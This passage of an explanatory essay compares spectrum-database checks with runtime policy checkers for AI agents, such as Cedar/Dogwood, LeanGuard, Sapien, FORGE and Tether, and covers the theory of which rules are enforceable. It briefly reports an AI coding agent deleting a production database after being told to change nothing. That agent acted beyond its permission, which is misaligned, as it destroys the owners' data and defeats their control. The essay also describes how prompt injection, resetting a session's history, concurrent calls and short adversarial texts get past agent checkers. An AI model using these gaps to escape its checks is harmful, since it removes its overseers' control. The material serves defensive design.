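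NAB checked the trial system and found several faults, according to *Comments of the National Association of Broadcasters* (2018). One station appeared on a channel it had left about a month earlier, and a station in Green Bay, Wisconsin, was missing. The list of fixed devices was empty at first and later showed 391 devices, while Google's list had 943. NAB could not test registration because Nominet charged a fee for it.

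The FCC gave final approval on 19 September, after Nominet said it had resolved the problems with its channel data. NAB then paid an engineering firm to examine the database again. The firm analysed 26 locations, and at more than three-quarters of them the database wrongly listed at least one channel as available. Inside Towers' *NAB Says TV White Spaces Database is Full of Errors* (2018) reports that Nominet had incorrect channel information for at least 200 full-power stations. NAB asked the FCC on 19 October to revoke the approval until Nominet corrected the errors. Five days later, Nominet changed its procedure for importing station data.

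The FCC's *Second Order on Reconsideration, Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, and Order* (2022) traces the errors to a change in the agency's records. Nominet was the first operator required to use a new licensing system, which often contains several records for one station, such as those for its current licence, a permit for future changes and a backup transmitter. Nominet's software had to pick the record that described how the station was operating at the time. FCC engineers had tested this software on a trial database, but Nominet apparently left some updates out of the version it released.

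In January 2022 the FCC refused to revoke Nominet's approval. It attributed the errors to the new licensing system and an oversight, noted that Nominet had corrected them promptly, and found no fundamental deficiency in the operator. The decision made little practical difference by then, because Nominet had transferred the database to RED Technologies in 2020, and Eggerton reports that NAB was no longer pressing the case.

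Revocation would have been a harsh penalty for errors that Nominet fixed within days. But the FCC had tested one version of the database and users got another, much as happened with the firmware of some certified 5 GHz devices. NAB had suggested testing databases with real white-space devices, but the FCC replied that this would not have prevented the errors. Comparing the released database with actual station records revealed them, but the incumbents had to pay for that check themselves. The FCC's order mentions no interference from the errors, though so few devices were in use that interference was unlikely.

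### Checks on CBRS registrations

Next TV's *NAB to FCC* reports that in April 2015 NAB warned the FCC against using the same kind of database in other bands. The CBRS rules that the FCC issued that year have more safeguards, but they still rely on professional installers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a base station that no professional has installed must check its own location and report any significant move. If a professional installs the station, the installer may supply the coordinates. The rules require professional installation for all high-power stations, so the FCC still allows manual entry for the most powerful CBRS stations, although it has ended the practice for new white-space devices.

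CBRS installers are more accountable than their white-space counterparts were. According to Google Cloud's *Register and deregister a CBSD*, most base stations need a certified professional installer to verify the installation. The installer digitally signs the details, so the database can verify who vouched for them and whether anyone has changed them since. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot errors and grant suspension* explains that Google's database rejects a registration that also includes an unsigned copy of the details, even if the two copies match.

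A signature gives the installer a reason to be careful, but the details can still be false. Professional installers also break rules. NAB found a white paper in which an installer authorised by a white-space manufacturer described fitting stronger antennas to improve a device, although the FCC had approved the device only with the antenna supplied.

Installers can also benefit from misstating some details. An installer must tell the CBRS database how accurate a radio's coordinates are. According to a post on the user forum of Cambium Networks, an equipment manufacturer, the database assumes the worst position within the stated margin of error. An installer who claims more precision than the measurement supports might therefore get permission for more power.

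CBRS databases also check FCC identifiers, which should stop dummy identifiers like the one NAB found in 2015. This check is less effective against deliberate fraud, because every unit of a model has the same identifier on its label, where anyone can copy it. None of these checks can stop a station that never contacts a database. National Law Review's *FCC Issues Notice for ASR Violations* describes one such case. After an agent inspected the site, the FCC cited Envision Networks for breaking the CBRS registration rule.

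There seems to be no public record of false CBRS registrations like those in the white-space databases. But outsiders would struggle to find any, because CBRS databases are allowed to publish only combined figures for an area unless a registrant agrees to have its individual registration disclosed. This protects network owners' privacy but also prevents incumbents from checking the records as NAB did.

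## What can a written policy for an AI agent express?

A language model writes an AI agent's requests, and it may misread its task or follow instructions that someone has hidden in a web page or email, an attack called prompt injection. Developers have therefore begun to place policy checkers between agents and their tools, much as SRI did for radios. The checkers' policy languages differ in how much they can express. One rule, that customer data may not leave the company without a manager's approval, is enough to compare them.

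### Between the model and its tools

Ordinary software carries each tool call from the model to the tool, so a developer can put a checker between them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one called AgentCore Policy, which left its trial phase in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises customers to treat the model as untrusted and keep the policy checker outside the agent and its tools. Rules in the model's instructions can fail when injected text overrides them. Checks inside each tool are more reliable, but they scatter a company's rules across many programs, making them hard to audit. People who must approve every action get tired and may start approving without looking.

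In AgentCore, a gateway receives each tool call and blocks it unless a policy permits it. When an agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway leaves out any that the current policies would never permit.

This only works for calls that go through the gateway. An agent with another route to the internet could send customer data unchecked. Some checkers also receive too little information about a call. *Introducing Prempti* (2026), from the open-source software foundation CNCF, describes a checker for coding agents. If an agent writes a program and runs it, the checker receives the command that starts the program, but no record of what the program then does.

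### Rules about a single call

AgentCore's basic policies use Cedar, a language that AWS released as open source in 2023. A Cedar policy begins with "permit" or "forbid", followed by the user, the action and the resource it applies to. It can add conditions with "when" and exceptions with "unless". Cedar refuses a request if no permit policy applies or if any forbid policy does, regardless of the order of the policies.

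Suppose that the company's agents have a tool called SendExternalEmail. This is about as close as Cedar comes to the company's rule:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SendExternalEmail",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "manager"
};
```

The condition checks the user's role in their login token and allows only managers' agents to send email outside the company. This rule is too strict for other employees, whose agents can't email a caterer, and too loose for managers, whose agents can send out the whole customer list without anyone approving that email.

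Cedar is stateless, like SRI's radio checker, so it cannot look up an earlier approval. The policy author could add an "approved" field to the tool call, but the model would fill it in, and an injected instruction could make the model enter "yes". The role is better evidence because it comes from the login token, which the model cannot alter.

Cedar can also safely check some details that the model supplies. If a policy limits refunds to $500, understating the amount doesn't get around the limit, because the payment program pays the amount in the call. A field that only describes the call, such as "contains customer data: no", is not protected in this way, because it can be false without changing what the call does.

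A rule can also require approval at the moment of the call, which needs no memory of earlier events. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can require the user's confirmation when a payment exceeds a threshold. A company could also hold every external email for a manager's approval, but managers would soon face a long queue of harmless messages.

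Cedar's limits make its policies easy to analyse. The language has no loops or stored state, so a program can turn a set of policies into a mathematical formula and prove statements about every possible request. AWS gives several examples of mistakes this can find:

- A policy requires a customer to be in both the gold and platinum tiers, so it never permits anything.
- A policy permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, so it permits them all.
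- One policy permits gold customers' refunds below $100, but another forbids their refunds below $500, so the permission has no effect.

AgentCore rejects a set of policies with such errors and reports them to the author. The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, a discount policy excludes limited-edition products, and an editor adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders above 200 items. The new version permits an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old one refused, even though the added condition looks stricter. The analysis reports that the policy has become more permissive, but the author has to decide whether the company wants that.

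AWS has also checked Cedar itself. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), its engineers proved properties of a mathematical model of the checker, then tested whether the actual program behaves like the model.

### Rules about the order of calls

In the summer of 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions about what an agent did earlier. A Dogwood policy can come much closer to the company's rule:

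```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SendExternalEmail",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"ReadCustomerRecord"::response{
    eventResource: resource }
}
unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"RequestApproval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.message: context.input.message,
    output.approved: true }
};
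```

After an agent has read a customer record, this policy blocks its external emails unless a manager approved the same message within the past hour. A separate policy would permit external email in general. Without the line that compares the two messages, one approval would cover every email for the next hour.

The checker records a "request" event when it authorises a tool call and a "response" event when the call succeeds. Confusing the two can defeat a policy. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 limit that submits three $2,000 transfers at once. A policy that adds up responses allows all three because no transfer has completed yet, while one that adds up requests refuses the third.

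Single-use approvals appear to have a similar weakness. An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a transfer only if no other transfer has completed since the latest approval. Two transfers submitted together could both pass, because neither has completed when the checker examines the other. The research system described in *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) records a reservation before the tool runs, so a second attempt at a single-use operation fails even if the outcome of the first is still unknown.

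LeanGuard's rules use three operators that refer to the past. PREVIOUS means something was true at the last relevant event, ONCE means it happened at some earlier time, and SINCE means a condition has held ever since an earlier event. The company's rule could use ONCE to require a manager's approval and SINCE to require that nobody has edited the message since the approval. An author can restrict each operator to events about the same person, conversation or resource, so that approval of one email does not count for another.

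LeanGuard takes its evidence from the company's own records and ignores the model's descriptions of them. If a fact is missing, LeanGuard refuses the call. This matters for rules that contain "not". Suppose a rule allows emails that are "not marked as customer data", and the mark is missing because a database failed. A simple checker might treat the missing mark as false and allow the email, whereas LeanGuard treats it as an error.

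The team wrote its checker and policies in Lean, a programming language that can verify mathematical proofs. They gave the temporal rules a separate mathematical definition and proved that the checker's decisions match it for every possible history. Lean verifies the proof when someone builds the policy, so the proof adds no work to each call. The proof does not show that the policy expresses what the company meant.

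When LeanGuard refuses an agent's call, it can report which rule the call broke. Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for a similar call the policy would allow. If an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and asks for 70 more, the program can suggest 40 and prove that the policy permits it, provided the task allows a smaller amount. SRI's conditional answers for radios had much the same purpose. Sankar's team had not yet added the search to the running checker when they published.

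Sapien, a system by researchers mostly at Google, writes a new policy for each task. The paper, *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), argues that fixed rules suit a general assistant badly. Sending money is correct if the user asked for a refund to someone, but it is theft if the user asked for a summary of their inbox. So before the agent starts a task, a language model writes an initial policy using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, and text that the agent reads later cannot influence that policy.

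If an employee asks an agent to get a manager's approval and then send a customer called Acme its account summary, the policy might be:

```
read_account(customer="Acme") . request_approval@ok .
  send_external_email(to="Acme", body=PREDICATE(is_approved))
```

The dots mean "then", and `@ok` saves the details of the approval. `is_approved` is a short Python function that checks whether the manager approved this text. Other symbols allow a choice between calls, repetition, or two subtasks whose steps may alternate.

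Sapien's checker has to track how far the agent has progressed through this pattern and what it has saved. Sometimes the history fits the pattern in two ways. Suppose an agent must forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and each subtask begins with an email search. After two searches, either search could belong to either subtask, so the checker keeps both possibilities. When the agent forwards a message, the checker tests whether it is the Acme invoice and discards the possibility that does not fit.

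Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", leave the details to another source. Sapien then leaves a gap in the policy and fills it in after the agent has fetched the list, so anyone who can edit the list can influence what the agent may do.

Sapien assumes that the user's request is legitimate. If an employee asks the agent to email the customer list to a friend, Sapien will write a policy that allows it. Sapien can keep an agent to an employee's task, but a company that wants to restrict the employee also needs a permanent policy.

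These languages also can't be analyzed as fully as Cedar. Sapien's conditions can be any Python function, so no program can predict their results in every case. According to InfoQ, Cedar's formal analysis no longer works on a set of policies that contains Dogwood's temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

### Rules about where data came from

The Dogwood policy checks what happened before an email is sent, which does not establish what the email contains. It refuses a message to the caterer if the agent has read a customer record that day, even if the message contains nothing from that record. But it allows an agent to email out a customer summary received from another agent if the two work in separate sessions.

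FORGE, a system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe, tracks where data came from. It records every message, tool call and result as an event, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Its policies use Datalog, a rule language that researchers developed for databases. The company's rule takes three lines:

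```
CustomerData(e) :- CustomerRecord(e).
CustomerData(e) :- DependsOn(e, e2), CustomerData(e2).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), CustomerData(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line labels an event as customer data if it returned a customer record. The second line passes that label to every event that depends on a labelled one. Because this rule refers to itself, it can follow a chain of any length, such as from a record to a summary, then to a message for another agent, then to an email. The third line refuses any labelled external email that has no approval. The author would also have to define `HasApproval` so that it requires approval of that particular email.

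FORGE treats a model's output as depending on everything in the conversation history it received, because nobody can reliably tell which parts the model used. So if an agent reads a customer record and then writes to the caterer, FORGE blocks the email, like Dogwood. FORGE is more precise than Dogwood when several agents divide the work. It lets an agent write to the caterer if that agent has never received customer data, and it stops an agent that has received a customer summary from sending it out in any session.

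The checker has to store the network of events, or at least every event that could still affect a decision. In return, Datalog guarantees that each check ends with a single answer, in a time that grows at a manageable rate with the number of facts. A program can also look for contradictory or redundant rules in advance, although it may miss some when rules refer to themselves.

Datalog treats every fact it cannot derive as false. This is safe for approvals, because an email with no recorded approval stays in the company, but dangerous for data labels. If the company adds a new customer database and nobody labels it, the third line will not stop emails with data from it. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the facts are accurate and every relevant action passes through the checker.

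Agents that type commands into a computer are harder to track, because one command can read files, alter them and contact a website. Tether, a system from Google DeepMind and Google, runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026). It uses the requests and traffic to work out what the command did, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows them.

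Every file in Tether has a security label. A company could label its customer list Sensitive and use this rule for uploads:

```
rule keep_customer_data:
  on uploadNet(src, dest)
  if σ[src, content] ⊑ Public
  then allow else deny
```

The condition holds if the uploaded file's label is no more restrictive than Public. An agent may upload a public report, but if it then copies the customer list into the report, the report becomes Sensitive and Tether blocks the same upload command.

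Tether keeps a label for each file and another for the agent's working memory, and updates them after every action. The labels summarise the history of actions, so Tether does not need to search it. They can be too strict, because Tether treats any program that reads one file and then writes another as having moved data between them.

The team proved in Lean that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged and that adding a more permissive rule cannot cancel a refusal. A policy's author can also try to prove that no sequence of actions, however long, leads to a particular bad outcome under that policy.

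Deleting a file or overwriting it with a public one can lower its label, but Tether's published version has no action that declassifies data still in a file, so a manager's approval cannot clear the customer list for upload. The team omitted this action because its own policy did not need it, and considers it easy to add.

### Conditions that a second model judges

To find out whether an email to the caterer contains customer data, something has to read it. Sapien can put a yes-or-no question to a second language model. In simplified form, a policy could include this condition:

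```
def no_customer_data(body):
    return verify_with_ai("Is this email free of customer data?", body)
```

The second model receives only the question and the text it needs, so an attacker has fewer places to hide instructions than in the agent's full history. The checker does not need to remember anything else for this question. But nobody can prove that the answer will be correct, and the email might still contain instructions that mislead the second model.

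Tiffany and colleagues limit the damage from a wrong answer by using such questions only to narrow what the rest of the policy allows. If the second model wrongly approves an email, the agent can still send it only to the recipient in the policy. The company would lose this protection if it used the answer to decide which emails need a manager's approval, because a wrong answer would then release customer data that the approval rule would have stopped.

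Dogwood policies can use a model's judgement, expressed as a score. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a bank policy that refuses a dispute filing if a detector is at least 20% confident that the filing contains a US Social Security number. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that one policy can combine such a score with conditions on the current call and the session's history.

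*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that limits the model to filling in part of a form. The model answers fixed questions, such as whether a detail in a tool call came from an untrusted source, by choosing from a few possible answers. Ordinary code fills in the other fields and makes the decision. Before anyone uses the policy, a program called a solver searches for a combination of answers that the policy would allow but a stated safety requirement forbids. If it finds none, the policy is consistent with that requirement for every possible form. A wrong answer on the form can still lead to a wrong decision, as false coordinates did in the white-space databases.

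Four emails show how the example policies differ. None has a manager's approval, and the last column assumes that the second model judges every email correctly and that the policy refuses unapproved customer data:

| Email | Cedar | Dogwood | FORGE | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager's agent sends a customer list it has just read | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| An employee's agent writes to the caterer and has read no customer records | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |
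| An employee's agent writes to the caterer after reading a customer record | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| An employee's agent sends a customer summary it received from another agent in a separate session | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

The second model gets all four right only because the table assumes it makes no mistakes. A company that cannot tolerate a leak would do better to accept FORGE's unnecessary refusal in the third row and have a manager approve the email to the caterer.

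### From company rules to code

Companies' written rules for staff often leave out details that a program needs. For example, the rule "Customer data may not leave the company unless a manager approved it" does not state whether a customer's name alone counts as customer data, whether any manager can approve, or how long an approval lasts. An experienced employee can guess or ask, but a translator making the rule machine-readable has to settle each question before the checker runs.

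AWS offers a service in which a model translates such documents into Dogwood, and advises customers to remove common ambiguities first. A rule should state whether it counts attempts or successes, which period it covers, and whether "three transfers an hour" means three per customer or three per account. It should also state whether it takes effect at "at least three" actions or "more than three."

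Other rules cannot become policies however clearly someone writes them. AWS gives four examples:

- "Act in the customer's best financial interest" does not describe a particular action.
- A rule to remove Social Security numbers from a note asks the checker to edit a call, and it can only allow or refuse one.
- A ban on transfers at weekends fails because Dogwood has no way to look up the day of the week.
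- A daily limit across all of a customer's sessions fails because the checker examines one session at a time.

AWS's service sets such rules aside and translates the rest. A program then checks that each policy is valid and that the tools it names exist, and sends any errors back to the model for another attempt. These checks don't confirm that a policy has the intended meaning, so AWS tells customers to compare each policy with the original sentence.

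Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, counted how often translations go wrong. Their system first splits a document into clauses. A language model then turns each clause into possible rules, choosing conditions from a fixed list that a person has prepared. The model does this five times, and the system keeps rules that appear in most of the attempts. Before the vote, a program checks whether each rule can work with the available tools. It found these defects in the model's translations of an airline's and a shop's customer-service rules:

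| Defect | Airline (79 candidate rules) | Shop (53 candidate rules) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| It requires the customer's confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| It checks a detail that the tool call does not contain | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy it | 5 | 0 |
| It applies to every tool and the program cannot narrow it | 11 | 2 |

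Of the candidates, 37% of the airline's and 13% of the shop's had one of these defects. For example, the shop's policy required staff to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look customers up to authenticate them, until the customer was authenticated, so no conversation could have got past that step. The program repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

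The program examines each rule separately, so it can miss two rules that block each other's tools. It also cannot detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. A telecom company's policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the translated rule forbade payment requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a checker had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations. Replaying recordings takes little effort and needs no new tests, but it can only find errors that affect the recorded situations.

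Other teams rely more on comparing the rules with the text. Palumbo and colleagues check that every requirement has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the text. Sankar and colleagues had a model draft LeanGuard's rules, then corrected them by hand. The 45 rules cover three customer-service domains in 583 lines of Lean, which is short enough for a person to read in full. They translated only the parts of the written policies that a tool-call checker can enforce, and two of their rules are stricter than the original.

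### Checkers that need a memory

SRI's engineers refused to give their radio checker a memory. They feared that officials could not verify a program with unlimited possible states, and that the checker's decisions would depend on the quality of its stored information. LeanGuard partly addresses the first concern, because its proof covers every possible history.

InfoQ points out that Dogwood's policies are useless without a trustworthy log, which needs reliable timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage. The log may also contain sensitive data, so a company has to decide how long to keep it. The more events the log contains, the longer a policy decision can take.

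AWS's own service shows how such a memory can fail. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the service keeps a separate history for each session, and that the software calling the gateway chooses the session's identifier. If that software starts a new session, the history is empty, so an agent could read customer records in one session, save them, and email them in the next without triggering the Dogwood policy above. A condition can also cover at most the previous 24 hours. When someone adds or changes a temporal policy, the service ends the open sessions because their histories no longer match the rules. A stateless checker can load a new policy without this disruption.

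SRI relied on the radio's own software to track the history and send the checker a summary with each request. An equivalent design for an AI agent would let the model report that a manager had approved an email, but an injected instruction could make it report this falsely. Dogwood also adds a summary of the history to the request, but takes it from a log outside the model. Its software checks the log to determine whether a temporal condition holds and adds the result to the request. Cedar then makes a stateless decision. This keeps Cedar's part simple, but the software that maintains and reads the log needs as much scrutiny as the checker.

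## Which rules can no runtime checker enforce?

A checker that remembers earlier actions can enforce more rules than a stateless one, but there are some rules it cannot enforce with any amount of memory. Computer scientists have studied this limit since 2000, mostly for ordinary programs. Their results depend only on what a checker can observe and what it can stop, so they also apply to radios and AI agents. Many rules for agents are also difficult to enforce because they refer to things that nobody knows how to measure.

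### Checkers that can only stop a program

A trace is the sequence of actions in one run of a program, such as "read file, send email, delete file". It can be infinite, since some programs never stop. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. In symbols, P is the set of allowed traces, σ is any trace, σ[..i] is its first i steps and τ is a continuation:

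σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

"Never send a message after reading a file" is a safety property, because nothing a program does later can undo a violation. "Answer every request eventually" is not a safety property, because after any finite wait the answer might still come.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved that a checker which watches one run and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties. The checker sees a single run, so each run must satisfy or break the rule by itself. Because the checker can't see the future and the program might stop at any moment, it must halt a run whose beginning is unacceptable, even if a later action would have repaired it. It must also halt a bad run after a finite number of steps. Any rule that fits these conditions is a safety property. Checkers for AI agents usually refuse an action and let the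 agent try another, but Schneider found that this doesn't let a checker enforce any more rules.

A security automaton describes such a rule as a set of states and the moves allowed between them. For the file rule, the program starts in a state where it may do anything. Reading a file moves it to a state that has no move for sending a message, so the checker halts the program if it tries to send one.

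In another of Schneider's examples, from commerce, an automaton can forbid a seller from doing anything except providing the service once a customer has paid. The automaton cannot make the seller provide the service, because a seller who does nothing never takes a forbidden action.

### Checkers that can hold back or add actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a stronger checker, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Suppose a rule requires any program that takes an action to eventually write an audit record. The checker can hold back every action while reporting to the program that each one succeeded. When the program writes the record, the checker releases everything it has held. If the program never writes the record, none of its actions take effect, so the rule is not broken.

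The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite trace satisfies such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some duties to act eventually, but other such duties are not. Suppose an agent must eventually release every server it rents, and it always rents the next one before releasing the previous one. It obeys the rule because it eventually releases each server. But after the first rental, it always has at least one server it hasn't released, so the checker never reaches a point where it can safely let the held actions through.

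Holding an action back also works only if the action can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a checker cannot simulate sending an email, let the program read the reply, and then decide whether to send the email.

Many tool calls are like that email. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines checkers that must decide before an irreversible call takes effect. Its example is the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The checker may allow a payment that is never confirmed, or block one that the agent was about to confirm. Ray proves that such a checker can enforce only safety properties, even if it can replace one action with another. Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by redesigning the tool, for example by combining payment and confirmation in one call or by keeping payments pending until the confirmation arrives.

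### Events that a checker can see but not stop

Some safety properties are also unenforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A violation can be detected after a finite time, but halting the program can't prevent it because time keeps passing.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this observation into a general test. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the checker can prevent, and observable ones, which it can only notice, such as a clock tick or a system failure. Two of their rules have the same three-unit time limit:

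- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A checker can enforce this, because it can notice the failure, count the ticks and refuse logins.
- The system must deliver within three time units of a request. A checker cannot enforce this, because the violation occurs when the clock ticks once more without a delivery.

Roughly, a rule is enforceable only if every violation comes from a controllable action. Basin and colleagues also require that doing nothing complies with the rule, and that a program can always determine whether a partial run could still become an allowed one. If a rule has a finite number of states, a program can test in advance whether a checker could enforce it.

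This distinction helps explain the form of the CBRS rules. A rule that banned base stations from transmitting on a channel while a naval radar is using it would be unenforceable, because a ship's arrival could itself break it. Under the actual 300-second limit, only a transmission after the deadline breaks the rule, and a transmission is controllable.

### Four rules for radios and agents

| Kind of rule | Radio version | Agent version | Can a checker enforce it during a run? |
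|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on one action | Transmit at no more than 10 milliwatts | Pay no refund above $500 | Yes |
| Duty to act | Leave the channel after detecting radar | Answer every customer complaint | Radio: yes, with a deadline. Agent: no |
| Comparison of several runs | Offer the same channels to two radios that differ only in their owner | Offer the same loan to two applicants who differ only in sex | Not by watching one run |
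| Limit on a total | Keep the combined signal at a satellite dish below a threshold | Keep the combined requests to a shop's website below a threshold | Only if it covers everyone who contributes |

The radio's duty to leave a channel is easy to enforce because it amounts to a ban on transmitting after the deadline. CBRS heartbeats likewise turn a duty to stay in contact into a ban on transmitting without current permission. In both cases a silent radio protects the incumbent, but an agent that does nothing leaves the complaint unanswered. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge in Sapien that if an injected instruction persuades an agent to abandon its task, the agent makes no forbidden tool call and Sapien does not intervene. A company can set a timer that passes old complaints to an employee, but then the employee, not the checker, fulfils the duty.

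Equal treatment poses a different problem, because a single run can't show whether the agent followed the rule. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses that name for requirements on a system's whole set of possible traces, such as a limit on the average response time over all runs. A single slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast, so it can't be judged alone. Similarly, a loan offer at 9% interest doesn't show what the agent would have offered someone else.

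*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers 10 o'clock in a run where a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and 11 o'clock in a run where the same slot is a confidential job interview. Both times are free in both runs, so each offer is harmless by itself, but together they show that the secret reason influenced the offer.

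The rule requires two runs to produce the same offer if they match in everything the assistant may take into account. Their proof relies on the fact that a single run can never break this rule, because a violation takes two matching runs with different offers. A checker that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run pass, however intelligent the checker is.

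Pandey and colleagues then had nine language models judge such pairs of runs. When the models checked one action at a time, eight never flagged a problem in 30 trials each, and the ninth did so in three of its 30. When they were given both runs together, eight flagged the problem in every trial and the ninth in 17 of 30.

A company can still enforce equal treatment in other ways. It can accept false alarms, test the agent with matched pairs of cases, or remove the forbidden information before the agent decides. Removing the information also prevents any legitimate use of it, and other details, such as a first name, may still reveal an applicant's sex. Testing is simpler for a permission database. It should give identical answers to identical requests, so its operator can change the owner's name and compare the two results. A language model's answers vary by chance, so one difference between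 two runs proves little. Pandey and colleagues show that even many runs provide only statistical evidence.

A limit on a total is a safety property if the trace includes every contributor's actions. A checker then needs only a running total. In another of Pandey and colleagues' tests, an agent disclosed more of a user's calendar than the user had agreed to in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was permissible by itself. A guard that compared each action with the agent's purpose still allowed this in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented it entirely and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs.

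Running totals can make a set of rules harder to analyse in advance. Ray shows that a program can always work out whether a rule could ever block anything when the totals only rise, as in a daily spending cap. No program can do this in every case when a rule uses two totals that can fall as well as rise.

When the agents contributing to a total belong to different owners, each owner's checker has data on only part of that total, like a CBRS database without the other databases' records. Even FORGE, the multi-agent checker from Palumbo and colleagues, covers only the agents connected to it. A website could give each agent a fixed share. If it can serve 1,000 automated requests a minute and expects 50 agents, each may send 20 a minute. The total then stays within the limit, provided that every agent has a checker and no more than 50 arrive. But when only five agents are active, 900 of the 1,000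 requests go unused.

Such a quota replaces the real rule with a stricter one. Schneider notes that a checker can always enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter safety property, though this also forbids some harmless behaviour. In the extreme case, a ban on everything prevents every violation but makes the system useless.

### Rules without an agreed measurement

The theory assumes that the checker can recognise the actions a rule mentions, which can be difficult even for an action like sending a message. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send one, some of them obscure, and that a rule about sending holds only if its author has found them all. But people can at least agree on whether a message left the computer.

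People do not agree on what counts as breaking the rule "Do no harm to the customer." If a bank's agent refuses a loan, it may save the customer from debt or deny them money they badly need, and two experienced bankers with all the facts could disagree about which. A CBRS limit, by contrast, is a number of decibels at a stated place, so two engineers with good instruments should get nearly the same reading.

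A language model can judge such cases, but it makes mistakes. If a company makes the judge stricter to catch more harmful actions, the judge also blocks more harmless ones. Ray describes a way to set the threshold so that, on average, the judge misses no more than a chosen share of violations. This guarantee holds only if violations in use resemble those in the test set.

Ray tested this with 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 harmful ones. To meet a target of at most 5% missed, every judge had to block everything. With a target of 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones. The small sample explains part of this. Each trial used only about half of the harmful instructions to set the threshold, and the method adds one hypothetical miss to be safe. With 18 examples, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1 in 19, or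 5.3%, even for a judge that catches them all. More examples would lower that limit, but they would not make the judge better at distinguishing harmful instructions from harmless ones.

The guarantee also weakens when someone tries to deceive the judge. Ray found that adding a short text made 8 of the 11 judges tested miss a larger share of violations.

### Matching the rule to the enforcement

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) proposes choosing the type of enforcement based on how precise the rule is. Precise rules should get hard enforcement, meaning ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input. Fuzzy rules can only get statistical enforcement, from a trained model that is usually right. In the weakest type, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement, a developer writes the rule into the model's instructions and hopes the model follows it.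 Such instructions can guide an agent, but Baracaldo argues that they should not count as enforcement.

The clearest case for the proposal is an AI coding agent that deleted a company's production database after being clearly told to change nothing. The rule was precise, and ordinary access control could have denied the agent permission to delete anything. By contrast, Baracaldo considers the rule "prevent sycophancy". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. No code can detect it reliably, so the best available methods adjust the model's behaviour without any guarantee.

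Content moderation falls in between. Code can enforce a list of forbidden words perfectly, but a rule like "prevent hateful speech" needs a trained model. Baracaldo suggests using both in some cases, which is sensible because they fail differently. The list would block a news report that quotes a slur and pass an insult made of ordinary words. The model might handle both correctly, but there is no guarantee that it will.

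Some of the placements are less convincing. Baracaldo treats "remove Social Security numbers and names" as a precise rule that pattern-matching code can enforce. This works fairly well for the numbers, which have a fixed format, but less well for names, because some, such as "Rose" and "Mark", are also ordinary words.

The larger problem is that a precise rule can still be unenforceable. The equal-loan rule and a duty to answer each complaint within two days are both as precise as a spending limit, but no checker can enforce either by refusing individual actions. A developer should therefore also ask whether a violation can be detected in a single run, and whether it comes from an action that the checker can stop.

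Rules can also conflict. Baracaldo imagines an agent that is forbidden to send emails but must alert an emergency contact if its user is in danger of self-harm. If hard enforcement covers only the ban, the agent will reliably fail to alert the contact.

### What a proxy leaves out

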